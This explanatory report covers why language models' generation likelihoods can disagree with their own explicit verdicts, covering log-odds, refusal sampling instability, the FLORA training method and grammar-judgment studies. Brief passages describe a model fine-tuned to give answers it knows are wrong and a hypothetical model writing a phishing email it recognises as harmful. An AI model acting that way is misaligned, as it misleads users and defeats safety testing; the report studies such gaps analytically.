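# When a model's generation likelihoods disagree with its own explicit judgments

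## How a language model gives probabilities and how it gives judgments

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on such models. The same model can both answer a question and judge a proposed answer, and the two results sometimes conflict. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but when the user then asked whether "7+8=15" was true or false, it replied "False". The example comes from *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), which presents a benchmark of such conflicts. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that even frontier models may give high probability to responses they judge incorrect, and low probability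 to responses they judge correct.

The conflict does little harm in arithmetic, but it matters more when the text is harmful. Suppose a model judges a phishing email unacceptable whenever asked, yet gives that email a high probability as its reply to a certain request. A safety tester can then learn little from the verdict about what the model will write. Developers also use models to check and filter those same models' output, and such a filter is only as good as the model's verdicts.

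### Tokens and likelihood

A model handles text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) treats the probability of a token given its context as the basic unit of what a model computes. For example, a researcher can give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read the probabilities of "are" and "is" from its output layer, without asking it about grammar.

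The generation likelihood of a longer text is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text as the continuation of a given prompt. It is the product of the token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. Take the reply "I cannot help", and suppose that it consists of three tokens. The model gives "I" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "cannot" 0.8 after "I", and "help" 0.9 after "I cannot". The likelihood of the reply is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. (The model also assigns a probability to stopping there, which would lower the figure somewhat.)

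Multiplying many probabilities gives a tiny number, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, and the log-probability of the reply is their sum, −1.02. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

Length strongly affects a text's log-probability. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a log-probability of about −10.5, or roughly one chance in 38,000, even though each token is likely. Raw log-probabilities are therefore suited to comparing texts of similar length. To compare texts of different lengths, a researcher can divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. The probability of a reply also depends on the prompt. "I cannot help" may be a likely reply to a request for a phishing email and a very unlikely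 one to a request for a cake recipe.

### Sampling

To produce a reply, the software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Lower values favor the more probable tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one.

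A single sample shows that a reply is possible but gives little information about how probable it is. If a model refuses a certain request nine times in ten, a tester who samples once will most likely see a refusal and may record the model as safe. Even if the tester samples ten times, all ten replies will be refusals about 35% of the time.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this effect on 876 harmful prompts and four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sampled 20 replies to each prompt from each model, using four temperatures and five random seeds, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. One request for a copyrighted passage received ten refusals, seven partial answers and three compliant replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply agreed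 with the result of the full set of samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

Between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label even at temperature 0, so sampling does not explain all of the changes. Larsen attributes those at temperature 0 to small numerical differences in the hardware and to noise in the labeling. A single sample is more reliable for clear-cut requests than for borderline ones. Labels were least stable for requests about copyrighted material, where it is least clear what counts as harm, and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm fell below Larsen's threshold for stability.

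Repeated sampling can estimate how often a model refuses, but it is a poor way to measure the likelihood of one particular long text. A reply with a probability of 1 in 38,000 would typically take tens of thousands of samples to appear even once.

### Judgments and log-odds

An explicit judgment is the verdict a model gives when asked whether a text, answer or request is correct, acceptable or harmful. Researchers obtain it with a second prompt that contains the item and a question about it. They call the model a generator when they prompt it to produce an answer, and a validator when they prompt it to judge one. Li and colleagues, for example, prompt the generator for an innocuous reply to a question about how to accelerate global warming, then quote the reply in the validator prompt and ask whether it is harmful, yes or no. Other validator prompts contain two texts, and the model is asked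 to choose A or B.

The answer to such a question is a token, so it also has a probability. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The odds of "Yes" are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. An even split gives log-odds of 0, and the reverse split gives −1.39.

Log-odds preserve information that a one-word verdict loses. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a user posted the probabilities that two older models gave when asked whether a cashew apple is actually a berry. Both answered "no", but GPT-4o gave 67.9% to "no" and 32.1% to "yes", while GPT-4.1 gave 90.5% to "no" and 9.5% to "yes". The log-odds of "yes" are −0.75 for GPT-4o and −2.25 for GPT-4.1, so GPT-4o was much closer to even odds.

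A model splits the probability of each verdict among several spellings. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) add up the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes", with and without a leading space, do the same for "No", and take the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums. For the generator, they compute log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the first token of the answer. Both scores are then on the same kind of scale, and the researchers can calculate how strongly the scores correlate across many items.

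A judgment measured this way is also a likelihood, because it is the probability the model gives to "Yes" after a different prompt. When generator and validator disagree, the same network has given conflicting outputs under two prompts, and the measurement alone doesn't show which output better reflects what the model has learned.

Some validator prompts require more than a one-word answer. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a format that uses the probability of the label "Correct" with one in which the model reasons in writing and then gives a score from 1 to 10. In the second format, the score depends on the reasoning the model happens to sample, so it can change from run to run.

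### Four comparisons

Studies of disagreement between generation and judgment compare different pairs of things, so readers can easily mistake a result about one pair for a result about another.

| Comparison | What the study takes from generation | What the model judges or states |
|---|---|---|
| String likelihood against verdict | The log-probability of a text that the researcher supplies | Whether that text is correct or acceptable |
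| Sampled reply against verdict | A reply that the model writes | Whether that reply is correct or acceptable |
| Verdict on a request against the reply to it | A refusal, a partial answer or a full answer | Whether the request is harmful |
| Stated rule against conduct | Replies to a range of actual requests | Which rule it follows, or what it would do |

Comparing string likelihood with a verdict lets researchers examine texts that the model would seldom write by itself. *RankAlign* gives two examples from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. "Fruit" was the model's most probable next token after "Olives are a kind of", but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It answered "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" was a fairly unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". The olive case is the clearer conflict, because "dog" is an equally true way to finish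 the sentence about poodles and takes probability away from "mammal".

The 7+8 example compares a sampled reply with a verdict. This method needs no access to probabilities, so it works with any chatbot. *RankAlign* criticizes it for testing only the answers at the top of the model's distribution. A model could approve of every reply it gave in a test and still give appreciable probability to text that it would reject.

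Some studies compare a model's reply with its verdict on the request, not with a verdict on the reply itself. A model might label a request for lock-picking instructions harmful and then respond to it. That is a contradiction if the reply gives the instructions, but not necessarily if it gives a warning and a locksmith's phone number. The researcher therefore has to assess the reply before counting the case as a failure.

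A stated rule is even more general. A model might state that it never gives out drug doses and then give one. The statement may have described the model's behavior poorly, or the model may not have treated the request as covered by the rule. Counting mismatches cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Two gaps with similar names

The generator-validator gap is disagreement between what a model tends to produce and what it endorses when asked. The generation-verification gap is a difference in accuracy between judging answers and producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, illustrate it with a model that answers "Is Paris the capital of France?" more accurately than "What is the capital of France?" They point out that researchers use the term for several different things. Recognizing a fact can be easier than recalling it, checking the solution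 to a computational problem can be easier than finding one, and a model can prefer better prose than it can write.

Measuring disagreement, unlike measuring accuracy, doesn't require a correct answer to compare with. For example, a model that writes "7+8=16" and then judges the equation correct is consistent, even though its answer and its judgment are both wrong.

Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap in a third way, as the accuracy gained by using a model's own verdicts to filter or reweight its answers. They write it as *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*)]) − *J*(*f*), where *J* is the average quality of the answers, *f* is the model, *û* is the score the validator gives each answer, and *w* turns that score into a weight, for example 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard".

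The three measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a model writes ten answers to one question, and seven are right. When it validates them, it rejects all three wrong answers, but also three of the right ones. Its verdicts are therefore 70% accurate, the same as its answers, so the difference in accuracy is zero. Yet the model has rejected six of its own ten answers. This frequent disagreement makes the filter useful in this example, because the four remaining answers are all right. Filtering raises accuracy from 70% to 100%, a gap of 30 percentage points by the definition of Song and colleagues.

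### Safety training and refusal

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. Much of this safety training rewards replies that people prefer. In this report, a refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request, including a partial answer that omits the dangerous steps, although Larsen counts partial answers separately. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a computer. A high refusal rate by itself therefore does not show that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Larsen notes that common training methods optimize for human preferences and may not explicitly encourage a model to answer or refuse consistently when it receives the same request again.

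### Hidden probabilities in closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and read every token probability. Closed models run on their developers' servers, so users see only what the developer chooses to return. Hu and Levy reported in 2023 that OpenAI had stopped returning log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens for one of its models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface, described in *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, ignores requests for log-probabilities and rejects any temperature below 1 for recent Claude models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities, but J_Kvt found in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that this was intended.

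Some access to probabilities remains. A user's report on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes getting log-probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off. In October 2026 OpenAI also released a Decisions API, in which GPT-6 Luna chooses among fixed options. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, used it on medical questions and received a probability for each option, whereas the ordinary chat models in their study had to write their estimates as text. The API therefore gives the validator's probabilities for one closed model, but not the likelihood of a free-text reply.

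For most closed models, researchers must draw samples and count how often each answer appears. They often have to sample at temperature 1, where Larsen found that even three samples per prompt matched the full result only about 95% of the time. Direct comparisons of string likelihood with verdicts depend largely on open-weight models, which are sometimes very small. The models in *RankAlign* have two to three billion parameters.

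## Theory: when probability and judgment should agree

Even a perfectly consistent speaker gives low probability to many statements that it endorses. The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt add up to 1, so valid replies must share that total. Judging one reply valid, however, doesn't make the speaker less confident that another is valid. For example, a speaker asked to name an even number from 1 to 200 has 100 valid choices and, with no favorites, gives each a probability of 0.01. The same speaker is almost certain that 146 is even.

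Different wordings of the same answer also compete for probability. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same condition, but most speakers use the first far more often. A low likelihood for "myocardial infarction" may therefore reflect the rarity of the phrase rather than the model's confidence in the diagnosis.

### Competition between wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Researchers often tested such models on multiple-choice questions by taking the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option, and leave little for "whirlpool bath". Similarly,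 when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher likelihood than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divided an answer's likelihood after the question by its likelihood after a short neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on ARC-Easy, another such set, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

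Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much harm the competition can do. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Only 0.10 remains for all other strings. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45, so competition cannot have changed the result. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. For models that benefited from seeing the options, the PMI correction generally lowered accuracy. The correction also penalizes an answer that fits many questions, because such an answer is already likely before the model sees the question.

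Competition can have a larger effect on free-text replies because they come with no list of options. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a sentence's probability depends on how likely its message is as well as on whether it is grammatical. GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. In pairs of sentences with nearly the same message, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80% of the time. But when Hu and colleagues pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical sentence had a higher probability than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Likelihood carries information about validity, but a researcher has to control for the other influences to measure it.

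### The model and its theorem

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues use an idealized agent to derive a way to remove them. Given a prompt *x*, the agent is uncertain which replies are valid. It assigns a probability to each possible list *v*, which marks every reply *y* as valid (*v*<sub>*y*</sub> = 1) or invalid (*v*<sub>*y*</sub> = 0). The validator's probability for a reply, *p*<sub>V</sub>, is the total probability of the lists that mark it as valid.

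To answer, the agent draws a list according to these beliefs and then chooses a reply with probability π(*y* | *v*, *x*). The function π covers everything else that influences the choice, such as a preference for common words, but it assigns zero probability to any reply that the drawn list marks as invalid. When the prompt asks for an incorrect answer, the agent uses a second function, π′, which assigns zero probability to any reply that the list marks as valid. The two prompts produce two generator distributions, *p*<sub>G</sub> for correct answers and *p*<sub>G′</sub> for incorrect ones.

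The theorem says that, whenever the agent is neither certain that a reply is valid nor certain that it is invalid,

*p*<sub>V</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>V</sub>) = (*p*<sub>G</sub> / *p*<sub>G′</sub>) × *r*.

The left side is the validator's odds that the reply is valid. On the right, *r* compares how readily the agent gives the reply as an incorrect answer when the reply is invalid with how readily the agent gives it as a correct answer when it is valid.

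The proof starts from the rule, which implies that only lists that mark the reply as valid contribute to *p*<sub>G</sub>. Let *a* be the average of π over those lists, weighted by their probabilities. Then *p*<sub>G</sub> = *p*<sub>V</sub> × *a*. Similarly, *p*<sub>G′</sub> = (1 − *p*<sub>V</sub>) × *b*, where *b* is the average of π′ over the lists that mark the reply as invalid. Dividing the first equation by the second gives *p*<sub>G</sub> / *p*<sub>G′</sub> = [*p*<sub>V</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>V</sub>)] × (*a* / *b*). Multiplying both sides by *b* / *a*, which is *r*, gives the theorem.

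If the agent favors a common phrase equally in right and wrong answers, *a* equals *b* and *r* is 1. The frequency of the phrase then cancels out. Suppose *r* = 1 for both answers in this example:

| | Rare right answer | Common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is valid, according to the agent | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| How often the agent gives it when it is valid | 2% | 40% |
| Likelihood after a request for a correct answer | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04 |
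| Likelihood after a request for an incorrect answer | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 |
| Ratio of the two likelihoods | 9 | 1/9 |
| Validator's odds | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9 |

Raw likelihood puts the wrong answer first, at 0.04 against 0.018. The ratios reverse the order and match the validator's odds exactly.

For ranking, *r* need not be 1. The validator's log-odds equal log *p*<sub>G</sub> − log *p*<sub>G′</sub> + log *r*. If *r* is the same for every reply to a prompt, log *r* shifts all the scores equally and changes neither their order nor their correlation with the verdicts. If *r* varies between replies, it can change both.

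### Agreement and truth

The theorem relates the agent's replies to its beliefs, which may be false, as with the model that accepts its own "7+8=16". Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, had already combined a generator, prompted for both correct and incorrect answers, with a validator. Their method adjusts the generator and the validator toward agreement but penalizes them for moving far from the model's original probabilities, to keep them from settling on a shared error, such as Nairobi as Barack Obama's birthplace.

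Another theorem connects likelihood to truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) classifies a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff of 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible erroneous texts. If this rule misclassifies a share *m* of an even mix of valid texts and random errors, the model generates errors at a rate of at least 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ, where |*V*| is the number of valid texts and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the cutoff. The last two terms are small when possible errors greatly outnumber valid texts and the model is well calibrated. In that case, if the rule misclassifies 20% of the mix, at least about 40% of the model's output is wrong.

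The result applies to models before they are further trained as assistants. It also classifies texts as valid or not by applying a cutoff to the model's likelihoods, and the model's judgments when prompted could be more or less accurate than that. Kalai and colleagues' bound therefore explains why a model that cannot tell valid texts from errors will produce errors, but it does not limit how often a model rejects its own answers when asked.

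### FLORA: training the generator to match the validator

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues used their theorem to design a training method called FLORA. Given two replies to the same prompt, FLORA uses the model's own verdicts to decide which should rank higher, then trains the model to raise the preferred reply's corrected generator score relative to the other's. This training resembles direct preference optimization, a common way of training on pairs of better and worse replies. FLORA also adds the negative log-likelihood terms of ordinary fine-tuning, which directly raise the likelihood of training text.

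The correction has two versions. FLORA-Neg follows the theorem and subtracts the reply's log-probability after a request for an incorrect answer. FLORA-PMI instead subtracts the reply's log-probability with no prompt, which is close to the correction of Holtzman and colleagues.

The researchers tested both versions on three tasks:

- IFEval contains instructions with checkable constraints, such as a song without commas that has at least ten words in capitals.
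- HumanEval contains Python exercises, and a solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests. The researchers rewrote the variable names in correct solutions in capitals, to make the solutions valid but unlikely.
- The category task asks the model to complete sentences of the form "An example of a furniture is a", with answers from typical to unusual.

The models were Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 31B from Google and Qwen 3.5 9B from Alibaba. Each model judged a fixed set of right and wrong replies to each prompt.

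Correction helped even before any training. For one IFEval prompt, which asked for an email with at least ten placeholders about uncomfortable boots, Gemma 2's raw likelihood ranked a correct reply above an incorrect one only 43% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Subtracting the unprompted log-probability raised this to 85%. Across all IFEval test prompts, it raised ranking accuracy from 57.5% to 81.0% and the correlation with the validator from 0.163 to 0.440. Much of the apparent gap on this task was therefore an effect of frequency. The paper says that both corrections improve both measures on every task, but in its own HumanEval figures, the PMI correction raised Gemma 4's ranking accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% while lowering its correlation from 0.341 to 0.224.

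The next table shows the results after training, using the better FLORA version for each measure. The comparison methods are ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning only on examples where generator and validator already agree, and RankAlign, the earlier ranking method of Rodriguez and colleagues, which has no frequency correction. All scores, including those of the untrained models, use a correction at test time.

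| Task and model | Ranking accuracy: untrained | Best other training | FLORA | Correlation: untrained | Best other training | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma 2 9B | 78.2% | 74.9% | 85.1% | 0.355 | 0.299 | 0.628 |
| IFEval, Qwen 3.5 9B | 69.3% | 75.4% | 79.6% | 0.215 | 0.328 | 0.447 |
| HumanEval, Gemma 4 31B | 72.9% | 86.9% | 94.2% | 0.224 | 0.490 | 0.763 |
| HumanEval, Qwen 3.5 9B | 65.7% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 0.304 | 0.695 | 0.685 |
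| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 0.480 | 0.752 | 0.738 |
| Categories, Qwen 3.5 9B | 73.5% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0.429 | 0.704 | 0.694 |

FLORA beat every untrained model on both measures. Its advantage over other training methods was large on IFEval and, for Gemma 4, on HumanEval, but small or absent elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning ranked Qwen's Python solutions better than FLORA did. Removing the correction during training lowered FLORA's ranking accuracy by 6.6 points on IFEval, 6.3 on HumanEval and 1.6 on categories.

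These gains did little harm to the validator, whose accuracy rose by as much as 17 points on IFEval and HumanEval and fell by 0.6 to 2.5 points on categories, a drop within the margin of error. Choosing the wrong version of FLORA did more harm. FLORA-Neg reduced Gemma 2's ranking accuracy on IFEval from 78.2% to 60.8%, and a developer would need labeled examples to find out which version suits a task. The method also depends on a competent validator, and the researchers left out models whose verdicts ranked replies correctly no more than 65% of the time. They showed that FLORA improves the ordering of existing replies, many of them unlikely ones, but not that it improves a model's most probable answer.

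### How well real models fit the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the same beliefs determine both the replies and the verdicts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested a similar idea on three kinds of uncertain question: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs from a model, including stated probabilities, ratings, decisions and bets. They used some of the outputs to estimate the model's degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and the same decision could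 change when the prompt presented it as a bet.

In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (April 2025), Freedman and Toni concluded that models of that time lacked coherent beliefs about probability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reported that larger and more capable models came closer to following Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' beliefs were rarely exactly coherent but could generally be made so with modest adjustments. Treating a model as having a single set of beliefs is therefore a reasonable approximation for strong models but a poor one for weak models.

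Two facts limit this support. Smolin and Wilder compared judgments with decisions and did not measure the likelihood of free-text replies. They also found that a belief can change within a single run. When Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned in writing before stating a probability, about half of the variation in their answers to the same case depended on which reasoning they happened to write. A verdict that follows one chain of reasoning may therefore express a different belief from a reply that follows another.

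Training can also break the rule that an agent never says what it believes is invalid. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then gave wrong answers to new questions in its own words, but still assigned more probability to the true answers in multiple-choice form. The researchers produced this conflict deliberately, so the result does not show how common it is in ordinary models. The theorem shows how a violation would distort the score. Suppose the agent in the worked example also gives the common wrong answer 10% of the time when it believes that answer is invalid. The answer's likelihood rises from 0.04 to 0.13, and its ratio from 0.11 to 0.36, although the validator's odds are still 0.11.

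Prompts for incorrect answers are another weak point. Ross and Andreas (2025) point out in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* that research on reasoning mostly aims at correct output. They needed a dedicated method to make models better at producing the mistakes that students make. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked models for wrong answers and then screened the results, keeping a mathematics answer only if its final number differed from the correct one. The kind of error also varied widely. In their examples from Qwen2.5-7B, increasingly wrong answers placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, then in London, then afloat in the Gulf of Mexico.

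Such variation matters because it changes *r*. Suppose a model asked for a wrong answer usually gives absurd ones, and gives the plausible wrong answer from the worked example only 0.4% of the time when it believes that answer is invalid. Then *p*<sub>G′</sub> is 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.0036, and the ratio is 0.04 / 0.0036, or about 11. That exceeds the right answer's ratio of 9, so the corrected score ranks the wrong answer first. In this case *r* is 0.01, and multiplying the ratio by *r* would restore the correct odds of 1/9. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure *r* even in fairly simple cases. They argue that it should be close to 1 and treat FLORA's results as indirect support. Those results are mixed, since the version that relies on requests for wrong answers did poorly on IFEval with Gemma 2.

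### When "valid" means "acceptable to say"

All three FLORA tasks have checkable answers, so applying the theorem to harmful text is an inference beyond these experiments. The mathematics allows it, because *v*<sub>*y*</sub> = 1 can mean "acceptable to say" as well as "true". Jacob and colleagues likewise count value alignment as a form of correctness. But the equation requires the generator and the validator to apply the same standard, and typical safety prompts do not ensure this.

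Suppose a user requests a phishing email. The generator is prompted to write an email that does what the user wants, while the validator is prompted to judge whether the email is harmful. A model could assign a 95% probability to a draft fulfilling the request and a 95% probability to it being harmful. These beliefs are consistent, so the model could give the draft a high likelihood and also judge it harmful. The model would still be unsafe, since it would write text that it can recognize as harmful. Improving its judgments would not fix this, because the fault would be in how it chooses replies.

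A fair test would use three matched prompts, which ask the model for an acceptable reply, for an unacceptable reply, and whether a given reply is acceptable. Safety training interferes with the second. Suppose the model gives a phishing email a 5% chance of being acceptable, and would write it 10% of the time under either request if it judged that the email fit the request. The likelihoods are 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 for the acceptable request and 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 for the unacceptable one. Their ratio is 1/19, which matches the odds from the model's explicit judgment. Now suppose the model refuses 99% of requests for unacceptable replies. The second likelihood falls to 0.00095 and the ratio rises to about 5.3, so the email looks acceptable because the model usually refuses the request for an unacceptable reply.

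The PMI correction avoids that prompt, but it measures how much a request raises the probability of a reply, so the score would mostly reflect relevance. A request for a phishing email makes a phishing email much more probable, whether or not anyone should send it.

Competition between wordings affects refusals too, because a model can decline a request in many ways. It might refuse 90% of the time and still give any particular refusal a probability below one in a thousand. Comparing one refusal with one harmful reply could then suggest that the model prefers to comply. To measure its tendency to refuse, a researcher has to estimate the total probability of all refusals. Partial answers complicate this estimate. The theorem treats every reply as either valid or invalid, but a reply that explains how phishing works and omits the email may be neither.

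## Studies that compare probabilities with judgments item by item

Researchers can measure how closely a model's likelihoods and judgments agree by collecting both for the same items, such as pairs of sentences, possible answers to a question or pieces of code. With both scores for several hundred items, they can count contradictions and also check whether items with higher likelihoods receive stronger endorsements from the model. Linguists did much of this work because they wanted to know whether they could study a model's grammar by asking it questions.

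### Early tests of small models

In 2023 several linguists were asking models questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and using the answers to infer what the models had learned. Hu and Levy doubted that the answers could support such inferences. A model that handled questions perfectly would give "are" and "is" the same probabilities after "The keys to the cabinet" as after a prompt that quotes that phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, but nothing in a model's training guarantees that the probabilities will match.

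Hu and Levy compared a direct measurement with three kinds of prompt. For the direct measurement, they gave the model "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" and recorded the probability of "wings". The simplest prompt put a question about the next word before the same text. Another opened with "You are a helpful writing assistant" and gave an instruction instead of a question. The most complex prompt quoted the text first and then asked for the best next word, so the question separated the text from the place where the model had to continue it.

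They used these methods on four tasks:

| Task | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Supply the last word of the butterfly sentence | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items |
| Word comparison | Choose "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the" | 395 pairs |
| Sentence judgment | Say whether "Every child have studied" is a good sentence, with no other sentence to compare | 735 pairs, one sentence at a time |
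| Sentence comparison | Choose between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" | The same 735 pairs |

The six models, all now obsolete, were three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Measuring probabilities directly was nearly always the most accurate method. Models that could do the prompted grammar task at all did better when they saw both sentences together. Direct and prompted scores generally correlated less as the task moved away from predicting the next word and as the prompt became more complex. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not show that the model lacks knowledge of the grammar.

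Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explained the difference with the idea of task demands from developmental psychology. These are extra difficulties that can make a child fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure, such as a question that is hard to follow. If task demands also affect models, they should reduce the performance of weak models more than that of strong ones.

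Hu and Frank tested 13 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of which had received training as assistants. Two of their four tasks, word prediction and grammar, compared direct probabilities with prompted answers. The other two compared the answer a model wrote with the option to which it gave the highest probability. In one of these puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. (The coat costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first.)

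The less demanding method usually gave better results, and its advantage shrank as models grew. The statistical test confirmed this for every task except the puzzles, but in the Pythia family the gap hardly changed with size on several tasks. Hu and Frank also examined one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. Its direct word-prediction score soon leveled off at a high value, while its score on prompts asking about its predictions kept rising.

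Some of the disagreement in a small model therefore comes from difficulty handling the question rather than from conflicting assessments of the text. The same applies to the olive and poodle examples, which come from a model with only two billion parameters.

### Two scores for the same pair of sentences

If models' judgments disagreed with their probabilities only because the models had trouble with the question, the disagreement should disappear in models that answer such questions well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 billion parameters to 405 billion (Llama 3.1).

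Their first experiment used 1,048 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". For each pair, the direct score is

ΔDirect = log *P*(*S*<sub>1</sub>) − log *P*(*S*<sub>2</sub>),

where *S*<sub>1</sub> is the grammatical sentence and *S*<sub>2</sub> the ungrammatical one. A positive score means that the model finds the grammatical sentence more likely, and a larger score means a stronger preference. The two sentences have almost the same words and length, so most other influences on likelihood cancel out.

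For the prompted score, the model chooses between the sentences by answering "1" or "2". Song and colleagues ask twice, with the grammatical sentence first in prompt *p*<sub>1</sub> and second in prompt *p*<sub>2</sub>, and average the two log-odds:

ΔMeta = ½ × {[log *P*("1" | *p*<sub>1</sub>) − log *P*("2" | *p*<sub>1</sub>)] + [log *P*("2" | *p*<sub>2</sub>) − log *P*("1" | *p*<sub>2</sub>)]}.

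Suppose a model gives the grammatical sentence a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and ΔMeta is their average, 0.90. Averaging removes the model's general preference for answering "1". The researchers used eight wordings of the question. Three presented one sentence at a time, and several asked which sentence the model would be more likely to produce.

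Every model did better than chance by both methods, and most were highly accurate. The direct method was more accurate for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate for the rest. But the methods often failed on different pairs. Song and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 between the two methods, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance given each method's accuracy and 1 is perfect agreement.

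A kappa of 0.25 means that the methods' agreement is a quarter of the way from chance level to 100%, not that they agreed on a quarter of the pairs. Suppose that each method is right on 90% of pairs. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. A kappa of 0.25 would then mean agreement on 86.5%. In that case, only about a third of the pairs that one method gets wrong are pairs that the other also gets wrong. The methods make mostly different mistakes, which a researcher who checked accuracy alone would miss.

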